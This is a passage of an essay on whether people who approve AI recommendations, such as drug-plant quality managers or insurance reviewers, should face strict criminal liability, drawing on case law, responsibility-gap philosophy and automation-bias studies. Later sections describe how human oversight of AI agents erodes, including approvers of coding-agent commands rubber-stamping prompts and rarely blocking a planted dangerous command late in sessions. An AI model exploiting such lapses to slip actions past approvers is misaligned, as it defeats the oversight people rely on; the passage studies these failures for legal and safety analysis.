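The table shows how rank, time and authority might change the result under *Park*. In each row, a contaminated batch has reached patients even though everyone involved took reasonable care. The table assumes the strict reading of *Park*, so a court that followed Judge Gruender and required negligence would acquit everyone in it.

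| Who is on trial | Likely result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A quality manager who can hold any batch and order any test | Guilty, unless no available test would have found the fault | She had the power to check and to refuse |
| The same manager, with ten minutes a batch and no spare laboratory time | Probably guilty | She could still have held the batch, although a jury may sympathize |
| The same manager, if the plant director releases the batches she holds | Probably not guilty | Her refusal would have changed nothing |
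| A clerk who must countersign but cannot hold a batch or order a test | Probably not guilty | The signature carries no authority |
| A chief executive who approved the purchase of the system and never sees a batch | Probably guilty if they could have paid for better testing | *Park* covers authority over the conditions that led to the violation |

Most people who approve AI output have little reason to fear *Park*, because it applies to violations of particular laws, mainly on food, drugs and pollution. A claims reviewer who wrongly approves a denial of care would not normally violate one of those laws, nor would an official who cancels a grant. They may be sued, face a licensing complaint or lose their jobs, but holding them strictly liable under the criminal law would generally require a new statute.

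### Does opacity protect the approver?

Jason Downs, a lawyer writing for Hogan Lovells in 2024, thinks that *DeCoster* could give prosecutors a "roadmap" for convicting executives who did not know what an AI system had produced. By contrast, the lawyer Yavar Bathaee argues in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) that opaque AI can make it impossible to hold anyone responsible under the usual legal tests.

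Bathaee worries that those tests were designed for human conduct. To decide whether there was intent, a court looks for evidence of what somebody wanted, knew or expected. If a program finds its own way to a goal and nobody can reconstruct how, there may be no person who wanted, knew about or expected the harm. Causation raises a similar problem. The law often limits liability to harm that the defendant could have foreseen, and even the program's developers may not have foreseen what it would do.

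Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* gives the example of a small securities firm whose AI agent trades when the human traders are unavailable. A company's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees. If the agent does something that would be a crime for a trader, there may be no employee who intended it.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to because they concern different offenses. Bathaee's argument about intent is a serious obstacle to a fraud charge, but the *Park* misdemeanor does not require intent. A prosecutor who cannot show what anyone at the drug plant was thinking can still show that a bad batch shipped and that the manager had the power to hold it back.

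Downs is probably right that the legal route exists, but *DeCoster* is a less useful guide to it than the article suggests. The DeCosters had pleaded guilty and were appealing their prison sentences, although Downs describes the court as upholding their convictions. They had also seen years of positive salmonella tests, so the case is much weaker support for imprisoning a manager who had no warning.

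The politics have also changed since the article appeared. Downs cited a promise by Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, that prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences for offenses that the misuse of AI made significantly more dangerous. The 2025 executive order now discourages strict liability prosecutions but leaves *Park* in place. Downs also suggests that prosecutors could use sentencing rules on special skills and sophisticated methods against people who relied on AI output unknowingly. That reading seems too broad, since the rules target people who use their skill or an elaborate scheme to commit or hide an offense.

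Bathaee's argument about causation is weaker where a person has to approve the output. The quality manager cannot foresee which batch will be bad, but she can foresee that some will be if she knows the system's error rate. It may be hard to prove that a proper check would have made a difference. If she signs without looking but no test could have detected the contamination, an injured patient who sued her for negligence would probably lose, because a careful manager would have shipped the same batch. Prosecutors would not have to prove that a check would have helped if the plant's release procedure itself broke the manufacturing rules, since the batch would be adulterated either way.

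Bathaee proposes a sliding scale rather than strict liability. When AI acts autonomously, liability should depend on how transparent it is, how its makers or users constrained it, and how closely they monitored it. When AI only contributes to a human decision, the ordinary tests of intent and causation should still work to some extent. A plant that requires the quality manager's signature would therefore mostly look like an ordinary case, even if she signs everything the system recommends. The problems that worry Bathaee would arise at a plant where the software releases batches by itself.

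## Is it fair to punish an approver who was not at fault?

On the strict reading of *Park*, a court could convict a quality manager who ran every test a careful person would run but was unlucky with one batch. Defenders can argue that she accepted the risk when she took the job, that prosecutors would lose too many cases if they had to prove fault, or that somebody has to answer for the harm. These arguments about fairness do not depend on whether the threat of prosecution makes approvers more careful.

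### Did the approver accept the burden?

Burger justified the harshness of *Park* by saying that officers "voluntarily assume positions of authority" in businesses that affect public health. This argument is fairly persuasive for a chief executive. Nobody has to run a drug company, the job pays well, and a chief executive who finds the risk of conviction too high can spend more on testing.

The argument that approvers accept this liability voluntarily is much less persuasive for a claims reviewer whose employer installs an AI system and tells staff to start approving its recommendations. The reviewer could resign, but accepting a new duty to avoid unemployment is only weakly voluntary. Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, also notes that strict liability normally puts the cost of a dangerous activity on those who gain most from it. If AI makes claims cheaper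 to process, most of the gain presumably goes to the insurer.

The quality manager falls somewhere between the two. Her job is to protect patients, and she can hold any batch. If she took the job knowing the system's error rate, she accepted a known risk. If the company brought in the system later, she had agreed only to the risk of misjudging data she could read for herself.

One defense of the doctrine relies less on consent. Aagaard (2006), in *A Fresh Look at the Responsible Relation Doctrine*, argues that the doctrine punishes people for failing to do their jobs when that failure leads to a crime. On this view, it can cover anyone whose employer made them responsible for preventing violations, whatever their rank, including the quality manager. But if her job was to test each batch properly, and she did, it is hard to say what she failed to do. Aagaard also thinks the doctrine has no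 bearing on what state of mind a crime requires, so this defense explains why she had a duty but does not show that a court should convict her if she was careful.

An employer can also assign a duty that nobody could perform. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a responsibility should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the person's abilities and support, and compatible with their other duties. It gives the example of unrealistically expecting a person to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly. Giving a manager ten minutes to judge forty pages of statistics is similarly unrealistic, and a reviewer with a daily quota has conflicting duties. These criteria are meant to assess how organizations assign work, but they also suggest when it is unfair to say that someone accepted a burden.

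### Does a fault requirement reward ignorance?

Decisions in a company pass through many hands, which makes it hard to prove what any one person knew. If prosecutors must prove knowledge, executives are safest when nobody tells them about problems. The doctrine of willful blindness solves only part of this, since it probably does not cover a manager who switches off warnings before there is a specific problem to suspect.

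That is a good argument against requiring knowledge, but a weaker one against requiring negligence. Prosecutors can prove negligence by showing that the manager switched off the warnings, skipped the tests or never opened the results, and that a reasonable manager would have acted differently. They do not have to show what she believed about a particular batch.

A supporter of strict liability might reply that carelessness can also be hard to prove, and that a bad batch is itself evidence of it. The strength of that evidence depends on how common careless managers are. Suppose 100 plants use the invented system, each making 250 batches a year. Ninety of the managers catch nine out of ten bad batches, and the other ten approve everything. In a year, about 20 of the careful managers and nine of the careless ones will ship at least one bad batch, so most of the managers who could be convicted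 would have been careful. If only half of the managers were careful, about 11 careful managers and 46 careless ones would ship at least one.

Making convictions easier is also a doubtful justification in itself. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a scrap collector took three tons of rusting practice-bomb casings from an Air Force bombing range in Michigan in broad daylight and made $84 from them. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them. The trial judge would not let his lawyer argue that he had acted innocently, and the jury convicted him of knowingly converting government property. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the obvious effect of dropping the requirement of intent was "to ease the prosecution's path to conviction", and that judges should not do this on their own initiative to a crime as old as theft.

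### Must someone answer for the machine?

In *The responsibility gap*, the 2004 paper that named the problem, Matthias argues that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is justly responsible. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose what to do. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict the behavior of a machine that rewrites its own rules. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

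Matthias gives the example of software that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. If it wrongly tells a patient that they have cancer, the programmer can say that the design was the best available compromise. In a footnote, Matthias dismisses the idea of having a human expert verify each diagnosis. The software was meant for places without experts, and "nobody would need the machine in the first place" if every machine could have one.

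Companies now use AI in many areas where experts are available but slow or expensive, so Matthias's objection no longer rules out human approval. But an approver who cannot assess the output may lack the knowledge that responsibility requires, in which case signing identifies them without making them responsible.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls people who think the gap cannot be closed *fatalists*, and those who think existing institutions can cope with it *deflationists*. The deflationists are right about many approvals, because the people who chose the system, decided how much to test it or set the ten-minute limit may have been careless. But sometimes a bad batch will ship even though everyone took reasonable care.

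A senior person could accept responsibility for such cases in advance. *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013) proposes this for military robots that choose their own goals. Punishing such a robot would be pointless because it cannot suffer, and punishing a person who did not control it seems unfair. Under Champagne and Tonkens's "blank check", a president or general would agree, as a condition of holding office, to take the blame and punishment for whatever the robots do. They compare this to a ship's captain, who answers for the crew. They conclude that if nobody will agree to this, the army should not use the robots.

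An agreement to accept responsibility must be informed and unforced. Champagne and Tonkens write that a person who is forced to sign is not liable, and that whoever forced them arguably is. At a drug plant, their proposal supports holding the chief executive responsible if he or she agreed to it, but not punishing a reviewer who must click "approve" to keep a job.

Kiener objects that people cannot come to deserve blame by volunteering for it, any more than they become hateful by declaring that they are. Blame is appropriate if the general was at fault, with or without the agreement, and the agreement cannot make it appropriate otherwise. The objection also applies to criminal punishment, because a conviction condemns the person as well as imposing a penalty.

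In *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, Champagne and Tonkens (2023) extend the proposal to anyone who activates an autonomous robot. They reply to Kiener that this person is not a bystander, because the robot would have done nothing if nobody had vouched for it. They call this a kind of indirect fault.

The reply shows that the person contributed to the harm, but not that they did anything wrong. A surgeon who operates with great care may still be a cause of a patient's death. Kiener is right that accepting blame is different from deserving it. But agreements can create other obligations. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan owes the bank money if the friend defaults, despite having done nothing wrong. A chief executive could likewise promise to compensate patients harmed by the system, and it would be fair to enforce that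 promise.

Kiener thinks people can also make themselves *answerable*, which means owing the victims an explanation and perhaps an apology, help, or steps to prevent a repetition. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that a person who sets the terms on which an AI agent works is answerable for harm even if they took every reasonable precaution. Its example is a research leader whose AI assistant handles her correspondence. If the assistant sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, she owes her collaborator an answer. Blame becomes appropriate only if she can show neither that she did nothing wrong nor that it would be unfair to blame her.

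Their theory is about people who direct AI agents, but much the same could apply to someone who approves each output. It does not support strict criminal liability, which is a poor way to get an answer from someone because the court may treat the answer as irrelevant. Morissette's lawyer could not argue that his client had acted innocently, and Dotterweich's lawyer was largely unable to argue good faith. On the strict reading of *Park*, the quality manager's careful testing would also be no defense.

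### Two managers who did the same thing

Suppose two quality managers each approve a batch after identical tests. One batch is sound, but the other has a fault that only an extraordinary test would have found. On the strict reading of *Park*, only the second manager has committed a crime.

Philosophers call it moral luck when the blame a person receives depends partly on things outside their control. In a well-known example from Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect the driver to feel terrible, and might think less of him if he didn't, but we do not think he should be punished.

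For the two quality managers, luck determines whether there is a crime at all. Luck also affects punishment elsewhere in the law. For example, a drunk driver who kills someone normally receives a heavier sentence than one who gets home safely. But both drivers did something wrong, and luck affects only how severely the law punishes them for it.

Jackson offered a partial answer in *Morissette*. He wrote that the consequences of violating health or safety regulations are harmful or not "according to fortuity", so legislators punish the violation whether or not anyone gets hurt. Liability therefore doesn't depend on whether a patient happens to receive a contaminated dose, but a careful person can still be punished because their batch happened to be contaminated.

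This kind of bad luck would be common with the invented system. A manager who catches nine out of ten bad batches has a 22% risk of shipping at least one in a year, and about a 92% risk over ten years. Almost all such managers would eventually commit an offense, so inspectors and prosecutors would largely decide which of them faced trial.

Baum and colleagues argue that anyone who takes on a role must accept some bad luck. That seems fair when the result is having to explain oneself to a patient, but much less fair when it is a criminal record.

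### Fines, licenses and prison

Jackson did not reject crimes without intent altogether. Like Judge Murphy in the DeCosters' case decades later, he gave weight to whether the penalties were small and did little damage to reputation. The remark Burger quoted, that a defendant could usually have prevented the violation with reasonable care, also comes from *Morissette*. But someone who approves an opaque recommendation may be unable to prevent a violation even with reasonable care. An approver whose drug killed a patient would also suffer serious stigma, even if the fine was only $500.

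In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the rifle case that Judge Beam relied on, the U.S. Supreme Court gave more weight to the size of the penalty. Police found a rifle in Staples's home that someone had altered to fire automatically. Possessing such a gun without registering it carried up to ten years in prison. Staples testified that the rifle had never fired automatically in his possession. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew it could fire that way, since a gun may show no outward sign of the change and most gun owners do nothing wrong. Justice Clarence Thomas compared convicting him without that proof to imprisoning a car owner whose emissions rose above the legal limit between inspections without the owner's knowledge.

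An approver whose software becomes less accurate between tests is in a similar position. But *Staples* would probably not help the quality manager in court. The Court was interpreting a particular statute, and it distinguished ordinary guns from products such as dangerous drugs, whose sellers should expect strict regulation. Congress could also choose not to require proof of knowledge.

Whether it is fair to punish a careful approver depends a good deal on the penalty. A modest civil fine is the easiest to defend because it is close to a business cost, and someone who accepted authority and is well paid for it can reasonably bear it. The case is weaker for a reviewer who had no choice, and weaker still if the fine comes with a criminal conviction, as it does under *Park*.

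*Losing a license* may hurt far more than a fine, but its main purpose is to protect future patients. The licensing body should therefore ask whether the manager is fit to continue. One bad batch after proper testing is weak evidence that she is unfit. It might justify an investigation or a temporary suspension, but not ending her career. The body also can't claim that fault is too hard to prove if it can question her and examine her past work.

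Prison should require proof of fault. A quality manager does not plausibly agree, by taking the job, to go to prison for a mistake she took reasonable care to avoid. In a brief for the DeCosters' appeal, described in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *United States v. DeCoster*, business groups similarly argued that due process forbids imprisonment for a strict liability offense, while noting that the Supreme Court had allowed misdemeanor fines.

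Petrin would go much further. He argued in a 2012 critique that the *Park* doctrine imposes on individuals duties that the law should place only on the company. He rejects the two main justifications for the doctrine, allocating risk and deterring violations, and would confine it to rare and clearly defined cases of intentional or knowing misconduct. The objection to punishing blameless people does not require a rule this narrow. Petrin's rule would also exempt a manager who carelessly ignored test results, and managers would again be better off not knowing.

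### Is it a fault to sign what one cannot explain?

The approver discussed so far took reasonable care. Some people would say no such approver exists, because signing a recommendation one cannot explain is itself careless.

Medicine suggests that people can use something they cannot explain without being careless. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. They were not careless, because they had good evidence of what it did. A doctor who gave patients an untested compound because its inventor had a convincing theory would be careless, even though that doctor could explain more about the treatment.

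The same distinction applies to AI. Matthias points out that people cannot look up what a neural network has learned but can give it test cases and see how it responds. An opaque system can therefore have a well-documented record, which a system that gives fluent explanations may lack.

A useful record takes a lot of testing. Suppose a vendor shows that its system judged 20 batches correctly. Even if those batches were typical, the true error rate could be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out an error rate above 1% would take about 300 batches without a mistake, which is more than the invented plant makes in a year. The record can also go out of date. An aspirin tablet has the same ingredients as the ones in the trials, but a system that keeps learning, or that the vendor updates, may no longer behave as it did in testing.

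A system's record can make it careless to approve its recommendations without further checks. If the quality manager knows the error rate and still approves every batch unchecked, she is at fault even if she can explain exactly how the software works. She may be acting reasonably without understanding the software if she also has the laboratory test each batch.

Explanations are still useful in unusual cases. If the plant changes its supplier, the system's record with the old ingredients may not apply. A manager who knows what data the system uses is more likely to notice this. If she cannot tell whether the change matters, she should hold the batch until the laboratory has examined it.

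Refusing to use AI can also be careless. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that a commander who chooses a less discriminating human process over a more precise AI system accepts avoidable harm. So would a manager who insisted on a manual inspection that missed more contamination than the software did. But somebody has to have measured how well both methods work to know which is better. Baum and colleagues conclude that people should postpone using a high-risk system if they cannot properly oversee it.

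Approvers seldom run these tests themselves, so whether they are at fault depends partly on what they asked and what others told them. A quality manager who reads a sound validation report may generally rely on it, even if a colleague is later found to have falsified the data. She is careless if she never asks whether anyone tested the system, and she may be reckless if she learns that nobody did and signs anyway. If she objects and the plant director orders her to sign, most of the blame belongs to the director.

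## Would the threat of liability make approvers catch more errors?

An unfair rule might still be worth having if it protected enough patients. The threat of punishment can protect patients from AI errors only if it makes approvers look for errors and they can find them when they look.

### Can approvers find the errors?

Even experts often miss an AI system's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Because the researchers planted the errors, these results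 do not predict how often radiologists make mistakes at work.

Even trained doctors can be misled by AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those who received recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases. Physicians were free to ignore the recommendations, but about 70% used them, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

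*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to reach the right answer, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a comparison of cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. The rate of switching to a wrong answer was below 10% in both groups. Having to answer before seeing the AI's advice may partly explain this, since *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists it among the methods that reduce over-reliance on AI.

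The doctors in these experiments also had evidence of their own, such as a scan or a case history. A quality manager who sees only the recommendation "release" has nothing to check it against until she orders a test or opens the batch records.

### Do explanations help?

The evidence is mixed on whether better explanations help approvers catch errors, as they should if approvers miss errors because the system is opaque. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

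Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such explanations help doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

The paper's figures give limited support to that conclusion. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists accepted it about 30% of the time if they saw the model's reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time if they saw only the diagnosis. The model was also right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning, in 80% of cases rather than 75%. The explanations may therefore have helped mostly by giving doctors better advice and persuading them to take it. Radiologists who saw the list of alternatives, which resembles how doctors normally reason, did worse, accepting the model's top answer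 in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with used cars. In the study, 240 people judged car prices with help from an AI system that assessed both photographs and specifications. Some participants saw only its overall advice, while others also saw the two separate assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not its assessments agreed, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. Participants who could see the assessments still followed the advice more when the two agreed. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. Written explanations improved accuracy overall, but mainly by making people more willing to follow the advice.

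Mishra and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. Another review they cite found that AI advice improved people's decisions, but that adding explanations did not improve them further.

According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. If the software's explanation is that one temperature sensor looked normal, the quality manager can read the sensor, but checking forty pages of statistics may take her longer than testing the batch.

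### When approving becomes routine

Experiments usually give people a few minutes per case, but some approvers have much less. In 2023 the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a claims system at the American health insurer Cigna. An algorithm compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. Claims that did not match went to company doctors, who signed the denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

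Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that its reviews happened after patients had received care. It also denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but would not give details.

A doctor could easily have understood how PXDX matched diagnoses to treatments and still not have known whether a particular patient needed a test, because that information was in a file nobody opened. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Reviewing each for five minutes would have taken about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work. The threat of prosecution could have made this doctor refuse to sign, but the doctor still could not have reviewed all those claims properly.

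Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PXDX cases, so any fear of liability would have had to compete with pressure to work quickly.

In March 2025, a federal court in California let patients proceed with a class action against Cigna over PXDX, according to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025). The parties were still gathering evidence in August 2026, when their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) recorded that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The defendants are Cigna companies, not the doctors who signed the denials.

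Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that required human oversight in a 2022 paper. He argued that people are generally unable to do the checking these policies expect, and that requiring it can make a faulty system look acceptable. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about oversight if organizations design it well, but they warn that poor design can give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

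Recent figures on AI agents suggest that approval quickly becomes a habit. Claude Code, an Anthropic product that writes and runs software for users, asks permission before running commands when it is in manual mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests early in 2026, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August. Most of the commands are safe, so accepting them is not necessarily careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve.

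Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

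Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it ran the test to support its decision to replace most human approvals with that checker. The testers also had little to lose, because they were not working on their own projects. Still, the decline within a session should concern anyone who approves routine recommendations all day. The dangerous command was also one that testers could understand just by reading it.

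### Does being accountable make people check?

Psychologists began studying these mistakes in aviation. *Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed a simplified flying task. Half had a computerized aid that told them when to respond to events. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong but that their instruments never were.

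The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. On another six occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. They underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. Across all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89, compared with 84 for the others. A person can therefore benefit from a machine's help, know that it makes mistakes, and still fail to catch them.

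Two later experiments on whether accountability helps reached different results. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a flight simulator. Making the pilots accountable to the researchers had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students made fewer automation errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

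The pilots may have reacted less because their profession had already taught them to take mistakes seriously. If so, the threat of liability might improve an indifferent approver's work more than a conscientious one's. The finding about pilots who felt accountable is weaker evidence, since careful people may both feel accountable and check more. Wilkins notes in a 2019 Arizona State University thesis that most research on accountability concerns people dealing with other people, and that it is unclear how well the results apply to automation.

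A more recent hiring experiment gives some reason for doubt. Participants chose among job applicants with the help of an AI-based system. They checked its output more thoroughly when researchers had told them about its errors, but not when researchers had reminded them of their own responsibility. A reminder is much milder than a possible conviction, but the result suggests that telling the quality manager about the 1% error rate may do more good than telling her she is responsible.

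Supporters of liability can point to the participants in such studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earn more by finishing quickly. All four that found no bias used experts doing tasks like their normal work. The survey suggests that participants often go along with AI because they have no incentive to review it properly. This is a fair criticism of many experiments, and it applies to Anthropic's testers too.

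A personal stake does not always make people check what they approve. Most Claude Code users work on real projects, and they or their employers suffer if a command destroys something. Yet Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about a whole class of commands. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience.

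Making checks easier may help, as may raising the stakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. The report also notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability. But the experiments on doctors, car prices and coding agents varied the advice or the way people saw it, not the penalty for a mistake, so they don't show how a real threat of prosecution would affect someone using a current AI system.

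### Judging the decision or the result

An approver can be held accountable for how she reached a decision (the process) or for how well it turned out (the outcome). Strict liability concerns outcomes, while negligence mostly concerns process, although an injured patient must also show that the carelessness caused harm.

Psychologists have often found process accountability more useful than outcome accountability. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder. Accountability works best when people know beforehand that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. People who have already decided tend to defend their decision, and people who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it. A quality manager who knows that the plant director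 wants every batch released may therefore spend her effort justifying approval.

In 2017, Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues described a forecasting tournament in which they assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different forms of accountability for ten months. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their methods, and both groups did better than those who answered for neither. However, accountability for methods was better at getting people to share useful knowledge.

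The tournament may be a poor guide to the drug plant because forecasters regularly find out whether they were right. Even if she checks nothing, the quality manager approves only two or three bad batches a year, and she may never hear about some of them. She has little chance to learn from results, but a colleague could review her method every week.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) draws a similar distinction in measuring whether people rely on AI appropriately. If researchers grade only the outcome, a person who follows an excellent system counts as wrong whenever the system is wrong. The paper proposes grading the strategy instead, by asking whether the person followed the AI when it could be expected to outperform them. By that standard, the manager can make a good decision about a batch that later proves contaminated.

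### A simple model of the manager's incentives

Economic arguments for liability treat a penalty as a price on carelessness. Suppose a wrong release has a 50% chance of leading to a penalty, and the penalty would cost the quality manager $100,000. Let *p* be the chance that a batch is bad, *q* the chance that a bad release leads to a penalty, and *L* the size of the penalty. If she approves a batch without checking it, her expected cost is:

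*p* × *q* × *L* = 0.01 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $500

Checking the batch costs her $60, counting her time and the annoyance she causes by delaying the shipment. A good check lowers the chance of a bad release by 0.2 percentage points, from 1% to 0.8%, which saves her $100 in expected penalties, so she does it. A weak check lowers the chance by only 0.02 points and saves her $10, so she skips it.

The table compares her total expected cost under strict liability and under a negligence rule, assuming courts consider the good check reasonable care and the weak one careless.

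| What she does before approving | Chance of a bad release | Cost under strict liability | Cost under negligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1% | $500 | $500 |
| The good check | 0.8% | $460 | $60 |
| The weak check | 0.98% | $550 | $550 |

Both rules give her a reason to do the good check, but the reason is much stronger under negligence. She gains $440 by checking under negligence and $40 under strict liability. The check removes the threat of a penalty under negligence, but under strict liability she still faces an expected penalty of $400 on every batch she approves, however careful she has been.

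A negligence rule, however, depends on courts recognizing a good check. If they accepted the weak check as reasonable care, it too would reduce her cost to $60, and she would have a strong incentive to do a nearly useless check and keep a record of it. Strict liability avoids this problem because a check helps her only if it prevents bad releases.

At these prices, strict liability makes the $60 check worthwhile in the model only if it catches at least 12% of bad batches. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands overall, but only about 5% late in a session. If the manager caught bad batches at those rates, the check would be barely worth its cost at the overall rate and not worth it at the late-session rate. The tasks are very different, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests why the same penalty might stop encouraging checks as a reviewer tires.

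The best choice for the manager may not be the best one for patients. Suppose a contaminated batch does $1 million of harm. Even the weak check, which costs $60, then prevents an average of $200 of harm. But under strict liability she has no reason to do it, because it saves her only $10.

### What the model leaves out

The 50% chance of a penalty is far too high for *Park* prosecutions, which are rare. Nobody knows how many violations go unpunished, but suppose one bad release in a thousand led to a penalty. An unchecked batch would then cost the manager $1 on average, and the good check would save her 20 cents. For the check to save her $100 again, the penalty would have to be equivalent to a $50 million loss. Lawsuits, licensing complaints and the loss of her job may therefore influence her more than strict criminal liability.

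The model also treats a conviction as a sum of money. Someone who dreads a criminal record might take great care to avoid even a tiny chance of one. But people are poor at judging small risks and can err in either direction. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found in 2004 that people who learn the odds from experience tend to act as though rare events were less likely than they are. The quality manager learns largely from experience, and even if every bad batch came to light, she would have a 61% chance of seeing none in her first 50 approvals. A widely reported prosecution at another plant, however, might frighten her into overestimating the danger.

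Her employer can also weaken the threat by paying the penalty. If the company reimburses 90% of it, the good check saves her only $10 under strict liability, and she has no financial reason to do it. Legislators can restrict reimbursement, and an employer cannot serve a prison sentence for her. But a company that expects to pay gains a reason to improve the software or buy better tests, which she may be unable to do herself.

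The employer also largely decides what a check costs her. If doing the good check made her miss a daily target and lose $150 in pay, it would no longer be worthwhile for her under strict liability, though it still would be under negligence. A company could undo much of the penalty's effect with a monthly scorecard like Cigna's. It could also achieve more than the penalty does by giving her an hour per batch and praising her for finding problems.

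### Refusing good advice and following bad advice

Under strict liability, the manager can also protect herself by refusing to approve batches. Once she has done the good check, she can release the batch at an expected cost of $400 or hold it at no risk of a *Park* conviction. In the model, she holds it if doing so would cause her less than $400 worth of trouble at work. If she did this all year, she would stop about two more contaminated batches and nearly 248 good ones. In practice the company would probably replace her with someone less worried about prosecution. Under negligence she doesn't have this reason to hold the batch, because she has already done what the law requires.

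Doctors are known to protect themselves in similar ways. In *defensive medicine*, a doctor departs from good practice to reduce the risk of complaints and lawsuits, for example by ordering unnecessary tests or turning away high-risk patients. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025) report in *Explainability matters* that this practice is widespread in many countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan.

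Rejecting AI recommendations can lead to worse decisions when the AI is better than the person. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those who could use a language model scored 76%, hardly better than the 74% of those who could not. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Even without new liability to discourage them, the doctors were failing to benefit from much of the model's good advice.

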